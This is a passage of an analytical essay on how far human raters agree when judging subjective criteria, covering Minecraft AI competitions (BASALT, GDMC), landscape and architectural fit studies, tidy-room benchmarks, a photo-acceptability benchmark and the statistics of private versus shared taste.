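Milani and colleagues conclude that the programs were harder to tell apart on the pen and the house, and they collected extra answers on those tasks to steady the scores. This is a reasonable reading, but a rater may record a draw because two houses are equally good, because both players wandered about and built nothing, or because one house is handsome, the other is well placed, and the rater can't decide which matters more. For waterfalls, the direct questions help identify the draws in which nobody built anything. The house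 form had no question about whether the player had built a house, so an analyst would have to work this out from the other answers or the written justification.

A draw is one rater's judgment that neither player did better, so a high draw rate does not mean that raters disagree with each other. Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 pairs of videos, call 80 of them draws, and give ten wins to the left player and ten to the right. Their agreement can still vary widely. If they chose the same 80 draws and the same winners, kappa is 1. If their judgments are unrelated, they will agree on about 66 pairs by chance and kappa will be about 0. If their draws overlap as little as possible, they will agree on 60 pairs, all of them draws, and kappa will be about −0.18.

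A low draw rate is no better evidence of agreement. Raters who picked a winner at random whenever they were unsure would never call a draw, and those picks would only add noise to the ranking.

The draw rate also depends on which programs raters compare. The 2022 website chose each pair to reduce uncertainty in the ranking as much as possible. This probably favoured closely matched programs, so choosing pairs at random might have produced fewer draws.

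### Why the draws became less common

Milani and colleagues say that 80% of the answers in 2021 were draws, but the 2021 retrospective they cite doesn't contain this figure. Even if it is only roughly right, the fall to between 28% and 44% is large. They welcome the fall as an increase in "informative" answers and say it supports the new evaluation method, but acknowledge that the change of raters may have caused it.

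Better programs are one plausible explanation. In 2022, the organisers gave every team a program that could already walk around and explore the Minecraft world. The entries could all do this, and differed mainly in whether they managed to place blocks and act coherently. In 2021, the teams had made little progress on the house, and a rater has little reason to prefer one program over another when neither builds anything.

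The players also changed. The 2022 comparisons included two expert human players and a program that acted at random, none of which appear on the 2021 leaderboard. Raters could presumably tell these three from most of the others easily. With 17 players there are 136 possible pairings, and 45 of them involve at least one of the three. If those 45 never produced a draw and the other 91 kept the 2021 draw rate of 80%, the overall rate would fall to about 54%, even if the other programs, the raters and the forms stayed the same. This estimate is rough because the website did not use all pairings equally often. Still, the change in players could explain much of the fall.

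People differ in how readily they call a draw, and with only eight raters in 2021, two or three cautious ones could have raised the overall draw rate considerably. Individual habits mattered less in 2022, when no rater supplied more than about 10% of the answers. The 2021 contractors may have been unusually reluctant to choose, or they may have been right to call so many draws while the 2022 raters chose winners on weak evidence.

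The form may also have had an effect. A rater who has just decided that the left player had the better location, blocks and style will probably find it natural to choose the left player overall. Someone who answers the overall question directly may see two bad houses and call a draw. The wording of the options could matter too. After the 2021 competition, the winning team ran a small study with a form similar to the official one. Raters could answer "Agent 1", "Agent 2" or "None", and the team counted "None" as a draw. A rater might well answer "None" about two failed attempts even if one was slightly less bad.

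Removing careless answers in 2022 can't explain much of the gap. Even if all 417 removed answers had been draws, the draw rate before filtering would have been about 45%, still far below 80%.

The programs, players, raters and form all changed between the two competitions, so the draw rates alone don't show how much each change mattered. It would have helped to have the 2022 raters compare some of the 2021 videos using the 2022 form. If they had still judged most of those comparisons draws, the change in programs would be the likely explanation.

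### Would other raters have produced the same ranking?

In 2021, two different groups ranked the programs. During the competition, website visitors and the competitors themselves compared videos for a public leaderboard, with five $100 prizes awarded by lottery. The contractors then produced the final ranking, which Shah and colleagues describe as "completely different" from the public one. They blame the small number of comparisons behind the public ranking. That may be the whole explanation, but competitors were also rating their rivals, and AIcrowd gave possible sabotage as one reason for using contractors in the final round. The published results don't show how much of the difference came from noise, tactics or honest differences in taste.

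In *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*, the winning team, Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2022), collected 268 comparisons from seven raters. The comparisons covered three versions of a program and human players on all four tasks. On the waterfall task, the team's main program scored 26.5 for overall performance and the human players scored 24.4, so the team reports the surprising result that the program outperformed people. With so few ratings, however, the scores were uncertain by 1.4 and 1.6 points respectively, which leaves about one chance in six that the human players were really better.

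A year later, the 65 raters in the official competition placed both human experts above every program on all four tasks, including the waterfall. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because the two comparisons used different programs, people, videos and raters. The people in the earlier study were demonstrators whose videos the team had picked at random, and they may not have completed the task. The experts in 2022 were two of the organisers. The earlier raters also watched the programs' waterfalls in videos enlarged from 64 by 64 pixels, which probably made the scenery harder to judge.

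The 2022 ranking is more convincing for large differences than for small ones. On the house task, the two experts scored 2.34 and 2.28, the best program scored 1.11, and the program that acted at random scored −1.16. The other ten teams on the published leaderboard scored between −0.52 and 0.04. Such a wide gap between the experts and the random program would have been very unlikely if raters had answered without looking at the videos. But the second- and third-placed teams overall were only 0.07 apart, so the choice of raters could easily have decided their order.

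Milani and colleagues suggest using the random program as a routine check on the raters. The program should score badly on every question except the one about harm, where a player that achieves nothing can do very well. This check would catch a group of raters who clicked without watching, but it would not show whether careful raters agreed about style, since any reasonable idea of style would rank a proper house above a few scattered blocks.

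### The missing agreement figure

Neither the two retrospectives nor the paper on the *BEDD* dataset reports kappa, alpha or any other chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. So we know how often raters saw no difference between two waterfalls, but not how often two raters who watched the same pair chose the same one. The rankings show that raters' standards were similar enough for them to recognise an expert, but don't show that they would agree on which of two decent waterfalls is more scenic.

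The data released in *BEDD* may be enough to measure agreement between raters. Each record identifies the two players and the two videos, and includes the rater's overall choice, answers to the specific questions and written justification. Researchers can look for pairs of videos that more than one person rated and compare their judgments.

Milani and colleagues don't report how often two answers concerned the same pair of videos, but it may have happened many times. With 17 players and ten starting points, there are 1,360 possible pairs of videos for each task. If the website had drawn pairs at random, there would be roughly 200 such cases among the 731 answers about houses and about 170 among the 682 answers about waterfalls. A preference for close contests would increase the number, unless the website deliberately avoided repeats. In a few of these cases, the same person may have rated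 the pair twice, which would give some evidence of how consistently individuals judge the same videos.

Two hundred repeated judgements would be enough to estimate kappa usefully. With three possible answers and the draw rate seen for houses, the 95% confidence interval would extend roughly 0.1 in each direction, or somewhat more if many of the repeats involved the same few videos. An analyst could also calculate kappa separately for location, style and looks, to see if raters agree more about whether a house has the right blocks than about whether it is attractive.

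Such a figure would probably be lower than for pairs chosen at random if the repeated pairs were mostly close contests, because people disagree most about borderline cases, as they do with tidy rooms. The many failed attempts could raise it, because two raters who both call a draw when nobody built a waterfall count as agreeing, although they had no waterfalls to compare. Excluding those pairs would better show how much raters agree about scenery, but would leave fewer judgements.

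A future competition could avoid this uncertainty cheaply by having a second person rate some of the pairs. At $3.75 per answer, second ratings for 200 pairs would have cost $750 before fees, or about 5% of what the organisers spent in 2022.

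## How far do people agree on "scenic", "in keeping with the village" and "tidy"?

BASALT gives no agreement figure, but planners and architects have been making similar judgements about real places for much longer. Some of their studies measure how closely one person's judgement matches another's, while others measure how steady a large group's average is. The same ratings can score poorly on the first measure and very well on the second.

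### Scenic: one visitor or thirty

In the United States, ratings of scenery can become evidence in court. In *Rating reliability and representation validity in scenic landscape assessments*, Palmer and Hoffman (2001) cite a Supreme Court decision that experts in every field must show that their testimony is reliable and valid. They reviewed the research on landscape ratings and found that relatively few studies reported a reliability or validity coefficient. The studies that did report one gave "reason for some concern".

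Weak agreement is easy to overlook in this field because researchers often work with a group's average score for each view. Suppose a person's score is the sum of the view's general appeal and that person's own departure from it, which covers taste, mood and mistakes alike. If appeal varies between views with variance *V*, and the departures have variance *E*, the reliability of one person's scores is

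*r* = *V* / (*V* + *E*).

Averaging the scores of *k* people leaves *V* as it was and divides *E* by *k*, provided that people depart from the general view independently of each other. The reliability of the average is then

*R* = *V* / (*V* + *E*/*k*) = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*],

which psychologists call the Spearman–Brown formula. If *r* is only 0.25, *R* is 0.63 for five people, 0.77 for ten and 0.91 for thirty. Two separate groups of thirty would produce averages that correlate at about 0.91, although the scores of any two members correlate at 0.25.

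Whether 0.25 or 0.91 is relevant depends on whether a decision rests on one person's score or the average of thirty. If two views differ in general appeal by one standard deviation, and individual scores vary around that appeal in a bell curve, the average of thirty people will favour the more appealing view about 99% of the time. A single visitor will score it higher only about 66% of the time. A council choosing where to build a viewing platform can rely on the average, but an organiser with one rater for each waterfall has to accept the 66% figure.

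Averaging doesn't remove a departure that everyone in the group shares, such as a preference among landscape architects for wild scenery over farmland.

Feimer, Craik and Smardon compared rating methods for the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal land in the western United States. Reliability was low when only a few people rated the scenes, as the formula predicts. It was higher for scenes before a development than for the same kind of scenes afterwards, and higher when people rated the landscape directly than when they rated how much a development contrasted with it.

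That last result makes sense if people judge contrast by comparing two impressions, since the comparison carries the errors of both. Suppose ratings of the scene before and after each have a reliability of 0.80, with equal spread and independent errors, and correlate with each other at 0.60. The difference between them has a reliability of only

(0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.50.

A beautiful valley is usually still fairly beautiful with a road in it, so subtracting the "before" rating from the "after" rating cancels most of what the two measure but leaves their errors. Raters may well agree less about whether a house suits a village than about whether a waterfall is pretty, because they have to judge how a new thing relates to its surroundings. The comparison with the valley is loose, because people judging a village house don't have to rate the village before and after.

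Agreement also depends on how raters are shown the place. For the Bureau's contrast method, Feimer and colleagues found higher reliability when people saw the development simulated in photographs than when they had brief descriptions and artists' sketches. In *Gains in the Reliability of Landscape Simulations*, Kau, Ribe and colleagues had 132 people rate four computer simulations of a planned plaza in Eugene, Oregon, from 1 to 10. Two simulations used still views and two let people move around as in a video game, with a more and a less realistic version of each. Ratings generally varied least for the realistic still views, and letting people move around did not reduce the variation.

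Kau and colleagues also conclude that people without design training judged scenic beauty distinctly more reliably than people with it. Part of their evidence is weaker than it looks because it depends on group size. They measured reliability within each group by the standard error of its average, which is the spread of the scores divided by the square root of the number of people. With 92 people without design training and 40 with it, the designers' standard error would have been about 1.5 times as large even if the scores in both groups were equally spread out. Group size has less effect on another part of the evidence, which is that the designers' average rating of beauty shifted more from one simulation to another, although all four showed essentially the same plaza.

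A study of one plaza can't show whether people would distinguish it from an uglier one. Even if all 132 people had given it a 7, making the standard error zero, they might have given a car park a 7 as well. Scores for scenic beauty correlated at 0.82 with scores for how much people liked the plaza and would want to return, while the other correlations among the four qualities were all below 0.70. Many people may have answered both questions from the same overall feeling, rather than judging "scenic" separately.

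Professionals who share a method seem to judge visual impact fairly consistently. In *Three ways to assess reliability in professional visual impact assessment*, Palmer (2023) examined agreement between raters, agreement between firms, and the consistency of repeated ratings. He found reliability generally good, though perhaps short of the highest professional standard. This is more encouraging than his review with Hoffman, but it comes from a single case study of professionals. The comparison of two firms also suggested a subtle bias towards the client, which would be easy to miss when checking only one firm.

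### In keeping with the village

The 1980s argument over the glass pyramid at the Louvre in Paris shows how differently people can understand architectural fit. According to *Contextual compatibility in architecture* (1988), opponents saw the pyramid as an intrusion on the historic courtyard. Supporters called it pleasingly "insubstantial" and an appropriate symbol, since Napoleon I had campaigned in Egypt and helped to open the Louvre as a museum. Raters could therefore disagree about whether the pyramid fits, depending on whether they judge only its shapes and materials or also count historical associations.

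Even people who consider only a building's visible features may combine them differently. Malkawi, Nassar and Al-eideh (2009) ran two experiments on two competing explanations of how people judge whether a new building fits its surroundings. One is that people compare it with a mental prototype, roughly the average building in the area, and the other is that they go by how often its features occur among its neighbours. The two explanations often predict the same answer, but not always. In a village where half the houses have one storey and half have three, a new two-storey house is exactly average in height, yet none of its neighbours has two storeys. A rater who uses averages and one who counts shared features will disagree about this house even if they look at it equally carefully.

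Much of the research on fit measures the opinions of a whole population, which is weak evidence of how often two of its members agree. Pietrzak and Mendelberg argue in *Political Architecture* that Americans oppose new housing partly because it doesn't "fit" the neighbourhood in height and style. They test this with survey experiments that use realistic, closely matched images of buildings and streets. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that such an experiment found 60% support for a building that matched its street and 50% for one that didn't. With several thousand respondents, there would be little doubt that style affected support. But two people drawn at random would give the same answer about the matching building only 52% of the time, and about the other one 50%.

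The choice of raters can matter as much as their number. Brown and Gifford (2001), in *Architects predict lay evaluations of large contemporary buildings*, asked practising architects to predict how the public would rate particular buildings. The predictions correlated poorly with the public's actual ratings. Because the architects were predicting other people's taste, the result doesn't show that they disagreed with each other about the buildings. But it suggests that a small group of experts writing a criterion such as "in the style of the village" should be cautious about assuming that ordinary raters will apply it as intended.

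### Whole villages built by programs

A second Minecraft competition comes closer to the village house. In the Generative Design in Minecraft competition, or GDMC, entrants write programs that build an entire settlement on a landscape the program has not seen before. The raters include specialists in artificial intelligence, game design and urban planning. They score each program from 0 to 10 for adaptability, functionality, narrative and aesthetics. (Narrative is how well the settlement tells a story about its history and the people who live there.)

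Of these criteria, adaptability is the closest to "in keeping with the village". The original plan, *Generative Design in Minecraft (GDMC), Settlement Generation Competition* (2018), lists questions for raters to consider, such as whether the buildings adapt to the terrain, whether they use available materials, and whether the program builds different settlements on different maps. The list is explicitly incomplete, and its last question covers any other ways the settlement adapts. The new buildings have no existing village to match, so a high adaptability score means that the settlement suits its natural surroundings, such as a hillside or desert.

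*The AI Settlement Generation Challenge in Minecraft* (2021) reports that seven of the eight raters in the first year agreed on the overall winner. That means 21 of the 28 possible pairs of raters agreed, or 75%. But the winner's lead came mainly from adaptability and functionality, where its author had concentrated on placing buildings and roads sensibly. Scores for narrative and aesthetics were closer together. The raters may have agreed about which program put its roads in the right places without agreeing much about which settlement looked best.

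Raters agree less on the order of programs that have similar scores, even if they are just as careful. As an invented example, suppose each rater's scores depart from the general opinion by a standard deviation of 1.5 points in every category. If the programs differ in adaptability with a standard deviation of 1 point, the reliability of one rater's scores is 1 / (1 + 2.25), or 0.31, and the reliability of the average of eight raters is 0.78. If the programs differ in aesthetics with a standard deviation of only half a point, the reliability is 0.10 for one rater and 0.47 for eight. A reader who saw only the reliabilities could conclude that aesthetics is more subjective than adaptability, when the programs just differed less in aesthetics.

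Later researchers have tried to predict the human scores from things a computer can measure. *Comparing PCG metrics with Human Evaluation in Minecraft Settlement Generation* (2021) uses the scores from 2018, 2019 and 2020, which came from 8, 11 and 8 raters respectively. ("PCG" stands for procedural content generation, the making of game worlds by programs.) Each rater looked at three maps and then gave each program one score per category. *Automated Isovist Computation for Minecraft* (2022) tries another measure based on what a person could see from different points in the settlement. Both studies compare their measurements with each program's average score, which doesn't show how much the raters differed.

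The reliability of those averages also limits how closely any measure can match them. Even a perfect measure of the general opinion can be expected to correlate with a noisy average at no more than the square root of that average's reliability. With the invented aesthetics figure of 0.47, the limit for the average of eight raters is about 0.69. A researcher who found a correlation of 0.5 might be close to the best possible result without knowing it.

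Raters use a scale on which 5 stands for the work of a "naive human" and 10 for "superhuman performance". The first year's winner averaged 4.38. *Believable Minecraft Settlements by Means of Decentralised Iterative Planning* (2023) describes a later program that averaged 7.08 for aesthetics and 6.83 for narrative, well above the previous bests. The paper treats scores as comparable across all the competitions because the scale is absolute, which would be safe if the same people did the scoring every year. If raters vary in severity by a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two separate panels of eight will typically differ by about 0.75 points when they score the same settlement. A more lenient panel could therefore account for small improvements between years, though a jump from about 4 to about 7 would be hard to explain that way.

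Raters may also respond to things that the category names don't describe. *Believable Minecraft Settlements* cites an analysis by Hervé and colleagues of finer themes that GDMC raters tend to base their scores on. If one rater's aesthetics score depends mostly on variety and another's mostly on symmetry, a similar average can reflect quite different opinions.

### Tidy

Research on household robots tends to reduce "tidy" to whether each object belongs where it is. This is easier to score than how a room looks, but the scoring can hide how much people disagree.

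Housekeep, by Kant and colleagues, labels spots by majority vote, so spots with very different support can get the same label. If all ten people accepted a spot, every pair of them agreed. If they split eight to two, 29 of the 45 pairs agreed, or 64%. If they split six to four, only 21 pairs agreed, or 47%.

Small disagreements about objects add up over a whole room. Suppose a robot puts away twenty objects, each in a spot that 80% of people would accept. If people's opinions about different objects are unrelated, the chance that any one person accepts all twenty is 0.80 to the power of 20, or about 1%, even though every placement is correct by majority vote. On average, each person would find four objects in the wrong place, and which four would vary from person to person.

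Most people don't demand perfection. If everyone allowed up to four objects they thought were misplaced, about 63% would call the room tidy. With a limit of two, about 21% would. Verdicts on the same room can therefore differ greatly depending on how much mess people put up with, even with the same spread of opinion about where things go. A person's opinions about different objects are probably related, because an easy-going person will accept odd places for many things. That would make verdicts on whole rooms more varied than these figures suggest, with more people accepting everything and more objecting to a great deal.

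TidyBot's score of 91.2% doesn't depend on a majority vote, because it is measured against one set of preferences at a time. Suppose the user's housemate would put only 70% of the objects where the user would. If the robot's mistakes are spread evenly, about 64% of the objects will end up where both people want them. The housemate will find the robot much worse than the user does, though both are judging it accurately by their own preferences.

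Neither project's score measures how often two visitors would agree that a finished room is tidy. Evidence from another kind of practical work is more relevant, because raters had to decide whether a result was good enough to accept.

### Is this photograph good enough?

Solar installers and car repairers often have to photograph their work to prove they did it. *REALITYBENCH* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on eleven types of these photographs, using computer-generated images designed to look like phone pictures. For each type, a short written requirement describes what an acceptable picture shows. Six people judged about 30 images of each type as a check on the program that scores the models.

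The raters saw the written requirement but not the program's verdict. Two judged all the images, three judged 20 to 25 of each type, and one judged only two types, so each image received between four and five ratings on average. The figures below are for individual raters, and the alphas treat the two verdicts as unordered categories.

| What the photograph had to show | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
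| A readable repair-order board, with the car in view | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| A readable list of circuits beside a fuse panel | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| A readable equipment label, with some of the equipment in view | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| A roof bracket, its bolt and its metal flashing, close enough to judge | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| A readable number plate, straight on and filling most of the picture | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| The wiring under solar panels, close enough to judge | 0.78 | 0.56 |
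| An angle gauge lying on a solar panel, with a readable display | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| A tape measure standing upright against a panel, with a readable number | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| One side of a car, straight on, from about two car lengths | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| The skyline from the top of a roof, with a little of the roof in view | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Car damage, square on, from about an arm's length | 0.64 | 0.19 |

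The raters agreed most when the picture mainly had to be readable, and least about the car damage, where they had to judge the angle, the distance and whether enough of the next panel was visible. The required distance, "about an arm's length", is open to interpretation. Perrault and colleagues treat camera distances between 1.5 and 3 metres as a grey zone, and an image whose verdict depends only on a grey zone doesn't count for or against the AI models. They marked four such zones and therefore left 43 images out of the acceptability scores.

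Some of the disagreement may have come from how the requirements were written. The skyline requirement describes a set of pictures that together cover most directions, but the raters saw one picture at a time. They had to decide whether each picture could belong to an acceptable set, which is a less natural question than whether a whole set is acceptable.

The number plate caused such difficulty that Perrault and colleagues dropped it from the acceptability scores. Under the requirement, the picture must be a close-up in which the plate fills most of the frame and every character is legible, and raters must reject a wide shot in which the plate is "a smudge". The raters split over images in which the plate was sharp but small, because these met the demand for legibility but not the one for size. The alpha of 0.54 was not especially bad, since six of the ten requirements that stayed in the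 test had a lower one. The researchers presumably dropped the requirement less because of how much the raters disagreed than because they disagreed about one identifiable question and the wording supported both answers.

It was similarly unclear whether a photograph of the roof bracket was acceptable if it clearly showed that the bolt was missing. Perrault and colleagues think a photograph can document bad work perfectly well. But the instructions to the AI models also say that the picture will help prove that somebody did the work correctly, and a picture of a missing bolt proves the opposite. Because the task was ambiguous, the researchers left such images out of the acceptability scores.

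Four of the six raters were study authors, and the other two were their colleagues. People who helped to write the requirements, or who work beside those who did, would probably agree with each other more than strangers would. But the raters spent only 8 to 12 seconds on each image, including the time to answer further questions about it, and they were doing other work at the same time. More careful raters might have agreed more often.

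Perrault and colleagues also compared each rater with the majority of the others. Five of the six matched that majority on 76% to 92% of images, and the sixth, who had judged far fewer, on 67%. These figures tend to be higher than agreement between pairs for the same reason that average scenery scores are steadier than individual ones. For example, if every image has a right answer and each rater independently finds it 85% of the time, two raters will agree on about 75% of images, while one equally accurate rater will match the majority of three others on about 81%.

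The scoring program agreed with the raters' majority on 82% of the 95 images that Perrault and colleagues had set aside for this test. A program that rejected everything would have reached 65%, since the majority rejected 62 images. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.58. The program was stricter than the raters, rejecting 13 of the 33 images that the majority accepted and accepting only 4 of the 62 that the majority rejected. The test left out images on which the raters were evenly split, so the result doesn't cover the cases that people found hardest to decide.

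Raters who had not helped design the program averaged an F1 score of 0.59 against it. F1 combines the share of acceptable images that a rater accepts with the share of the rater's acceptances that are right, and its maximum is 1. The best of the 26 AI models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.61. Perrault and colleagues couldn't distinguish the best models from a single human rater, partly because single raters vary so much.

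### Which figures can be compared?

The table puts these results beside the PlaySuite ratings of progress in video games. It leaves out the BASALT draw rates, which don't measure agreement.

| Criterion | Source | Raters and scale | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenic beauty of one plaza | Kau and colleagues | 132 people, 1 to 10 | Standard error of the average | Group average |
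| Best settlement overall | *The AI Settlement Generation Challenge in Minecraft* | 8 people, 0 to 10 in four categories | 7 of 8 chose the same winner | Individual raters |
| Right place for an object | Kant and colleagues | 10 people, correct or not | More than half must accept | Group majority |
| Progress in a video game | Varghese and colleagues | 6 people, five levels | Alpha 0.624 | Individual raters |
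| Readable repair-order board | Perrault and colleagues | 5 people, acceptable or not | Alpha 0.86 | Individual raters |
| Readable number plate | Perrault and colleagues | 5 people, acceptable or not | Alpha 0.54 | Individual raters |
| Properly framed car damage | Perrault and colleagues | 6 people, acceptable or not | Alpha 0.19 | Individual raters |

Only the last three rows are close to a fair comparison, because nearly the same people judged a similar number of images in the same format, and the statistic is the same. With about 30 images per requirement, most of the alphas are uncertain by roughly 0.2 in each direction. The alphas for the car damage and the skyline are so close that we can't tell which is higher, but the gap between the car damage and the repair-order board is much too large to be due to chance in which images were chosen.

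Most of that gap probably comes from the criterion, though the board's figure is somewhat uncertain. Its raw agreement and alpha together suggest that the raters accepted only about one in ten of the 30 board images, so the alpha depends heavily on perhaps three images. Ten of the 30 had a defect in the board's texture. Perrault and colleagues later withdrew these ten from the test but kept the ratings of them in the agreement figures. If the defect made the writing unreadable, everyone would have found those images easy to reject.

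The mix of images explains other differences in the RealityBench figures. Raw agreement was 0.90 for the equipment label and 0.78 for the wiring, but their alphas were almost identical, at 0.58 and 0.56. The raters seem to have accepted about one label image in seven and about half of the wiring images, so chance agreement was roughly 0.76 for the labels and 0.50 for the wiring. Most of the label's higher raw agreement comes from its many obvious rejections.

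PlaySuite's 0.624 isn't directly comparable with the 0.54 for number plates, because its scoring gives partial credit for near misses, which isn't possible when the only options are acceptable and not acceptable. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that people find it easier to recognise progress in a game than to judge a photograph of a number plate.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough estimate of how many raters are needed to reach a given reliability. If alpha stands in for the reliability of one rater, reaching 0.80 takes one person for the repair-order board, about four for the number plate, and about seventeen for the car damage. With seventeen raters, the share who accept a given damage photograph would be fairly stable, but that share might be only about half for a picture taken from two metres away.

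## Is disagreement an error, a difference of taste or a different reading of the task?

Seventeen raters could show roughly what share of people accept a photograph of car damage, but not why the others reject it. Some may have looked carelessly, some may prefer a closer picture, and some may interpret "about an arm's length" differently. An organiser can reasonably discard a careless verdict, but it is much less clear what to do with an honest preference or a fair reading of unclear instructions.

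### Four parts of a score

Suppose raters score waterfalls out of ten, and all the scores together average 5. One waterfall averages 6, but Rosa gives it a 3. Rosa is strict, and her scores average 4, one point below the overall average, so we would expect her to give this waterfall a 5. Her score is two points lower than that. If she scored this waterfall on many different days, she might average 3.5. Then 1.5 of the two points would reflect a lasting dislike of it, perhaps because the water hides the valley, and the other half point would depend on the day.

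Generalizability theory is a statistical method for splitting up a whole set of scores in this way. It treats the raters and days in a study as a sample of all those that would have worked equally well, and estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. Statisticians call these amounts variance components.

In *Noise*, a book about inconsistent judgements by doctors, courts and companies, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) name three kinds of variation in judgement that don't come from the case itself. A review of the book in strategy+business, *How noisy is your company*, gives an example of each. Level noise appears when some judges are generally harsher towards bank robbers than others. Pattern noise appears when insurance underwriters recommend different prices for one specific policy. Occasion noise appears when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently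 on different days.

The shares below are invented, and they add up to all the variation in a set of waterfall scores.

| Source of variation | Name in *Noise* | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The waterfall's own quality | Not noise | 0.30 |
| The rater's severity | Level noise | 0.15 |
| The rater's stable reaction to this waterfall | Pattern noise | 0.35 |
| Change from one occasion to the next | Occasion noise | 0.20 |

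When two people score the same waterfalls, their scores share only the effect of each waterfall's quality, so they correlate at 0.30 if differences in severity count as disagreement. When one person scores the waterfalls twice, severity and personal likes and dislikes also stay the same, so the two rounds correlate at 0.30 (quality) + 0.15 (severity) + 0.35 (likes and dislikes) = 0.80. If only the order of the waterfalls matters, severity is excluded, and the correlations become 0.30 / 0.85 = 0.35 between two people and 0.65 / 0.85 = 0.76 between one person's two rounds.

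Differences from one occasion to the next account for only 0.20 of the 0.70 that separates the raters, or 29%, while stable personal reactions account for half. The low agreement of 0.30 therefore doesn't mainly reflect inattention.

Calling the 0.30 "quality" also slightly overstates it, because it measures only what these raters have in common. Chamberlain (2022) points out in *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* that people may share a preference because of similar experiences rather than anything in the object. For example, raters who grew up with the same calendar photographs might agree on what is "scenic" for that reason.

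### Why people have to rate things twice

When each person rates each item only once, nobody can separate pattern noise from occasion noise. Consider two hypothetical panels that score the same waterfalls once, with the same shares for quality and severity as before. Raters on the first panel have firm and unusual tastes, so pattern noise is 0.55 and occasion noise is zero. Raters on the second all have the same taste but rush, so pattern noise is zero and occasion noise is 0.55. Both panels will show a correlation of 0.30 between raters, and adding a thousand raters to each would not reveal the difference. A second round of scoring would, because the first panel's scores would match its earlier ones perfectly, while the second panel's would correlate with its earlier ones at only 0.45.

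The low alpha for the car-damage photographs may likewise mean either that the raters had firm but different ideas about distance or that they were guessing.

*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* compares how closely people's ratings of unfamiliar faces matched their own earlier ratings and other people's. For gender, the correlations were 0.87 with their own ratings and 0.79 with other people's, so nearly everything that was stable in one person's ratings was shared by the others. For dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37. People were less consistent with themselves about dominance, but that explains only part of the lower agreement. The rest came from stable differences between people.

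In a second round, raters who remember their earlier answers will look more consistent than they are, so researchers usually wait a week or so and change the order. More seriously, a rater who has misunderstood the task will probably misunderstand it again. If one rater keeps passing the room with toys under the bed, researchers will class this as a stable personal reaction, just like Rosa's dislike of hidden valleys. Repetition can therefore rule out carelessness, but it can't show that the remaining disagreement is a matter of taste.

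### Shared and private taste

Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, applied this method to ratings of facial attractiveness. He argued that, as with scenery, average ratings can be reliable even when individuals agree little. Many psychologists had concluded from very reliable averages that people largely agree about which faces are attractive. Hönekopp defined shared taste as the standards that make two raters agree to some extent, and private taste as one rater's standards that lead to repeatable disagreement with shared taste.

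In his first experiment, 31 people in Germany rated photographs of 77 faces from 1 to 7, and rated them again a week later. Two raters' scores correlated at about 0.40 on average, and one rater's two rounds at 0.74. Differences between the faces explained 34% of the variation, and stable reactions to particular faces explained 33%. Severity explained 13%, and 18% was unexplained change. Hönekopp's "beholder index" is the private part divided by the private and shared parts together:

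0.33 / (0.33 + 0.34) ≈ 0.49.

If a rater's overall severity also counts as private taste, the index is 0.57. Hönekopp reports the index both ways because a low scorer may merely use the scale differently or may really find the faces less attractive. His third experiment, with 100 students, suggests that at least some of the difference in severity reflects a real difference in attraction. Students who gave lower scores also tended to spend less time looking at the faces, although the correlations were only 0.23 to 0.31.

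The index without severity ranged from 0.44 to 0.56 across the three experiments. It was highest in the second, in which Hönekopp deliberately used Asian, Black and white raters and faces. People rated faces of their own group slightly higher than other faces, at 3.5 on average compared with 3.3, so most private taste evidently did not depend on the rater's group.

The index depends heavily on how much the faces differ. It rose to 0.84 when Hönekopp analysed only the faces with middling average scores, and fell to 0.35 when he analysed only the most and least attractive ones. Private taste hardly changed (0.64 for the middling faces and 0.68 for the extreme ones), but shared taste increased from 0.13 to 1.26. Raters who agree well on all the entrants in a competition may therefore choose among closely matched finalists mostly by private taste.

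Private taste affects ratings of abstract paintings more than ratings of faces. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces twice, a week apart. Among the women who judged by their own taste, the index of private taste, excluding differences in raters' severity, was 0.74 for the paintings and 0.36 for the faces.

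### What this suggests for waterfalls and houses

Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018) compared natural scenes with buildings in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts of human culture*. In their first experiment, different groups of people judged faces, natural landscapes, the outsides of buildings, interiors and artworks. In the second, the same people judged both landscapes and the outsides of buildings, which made the comparison more sensitive. They agreed with each other significantly more about the landscapes. People were as consistent with themselves about buildings as about landscapes, so carelessness does not explain the lower agreement about buildings.

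The clearest figures on the size of the gap are those that Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024) recalculated from Vessel and colleagues' data for *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*. The first column of numbers shows the average correlation between one person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. The other two columns are rough conversions of that figure. In a large group, the correlation between two individuals is about the square of the first figure. If ratings follow a bell curve, that correlation determines how often two people would prefer the same picture from a random pair.

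| What people judged | One person with the average of the others | Two individuals | Same choice from a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.85 | 0.72 | 76% |
| Natural landscapes | 0.60 | 0.36 | 62% |
| Interiors | 0.40 | 0.16 | 55% |
| Outsides of buildings | 0.38 | 0.14 | 55% |
| Artworks | 0.31 | 0.10 | 53% |

Two people choosing the better-looking of two buildings would agree only slightly more often than the 50% expected from tossing coins, even if each would usually make the same choice a week later.

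According to *Beautiful nature* (2018), a statement by the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, the order was much the same when researchers measured how much people wanted to see a picture by letting them press keys rapidly to keep it on the screen. Vessel suggests that people value similar features in faces and landscapes because these matter more for everyday decisions. In landscapes, the features include open views and water.

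The explanation fits voices less well. Bruder and colleagues expected people to agree more about lullabies, which exist in every culture, than about opera. Their 62 listeners rated 330 recordings twice, and agreement was about the same for both (0.51 and 0.49 on the measure in the table's first column of numbers) and lower for pop songs (0.40). So "natural" and "man-made" may not be the categories that matter, even if landscapes and buildings do differ.

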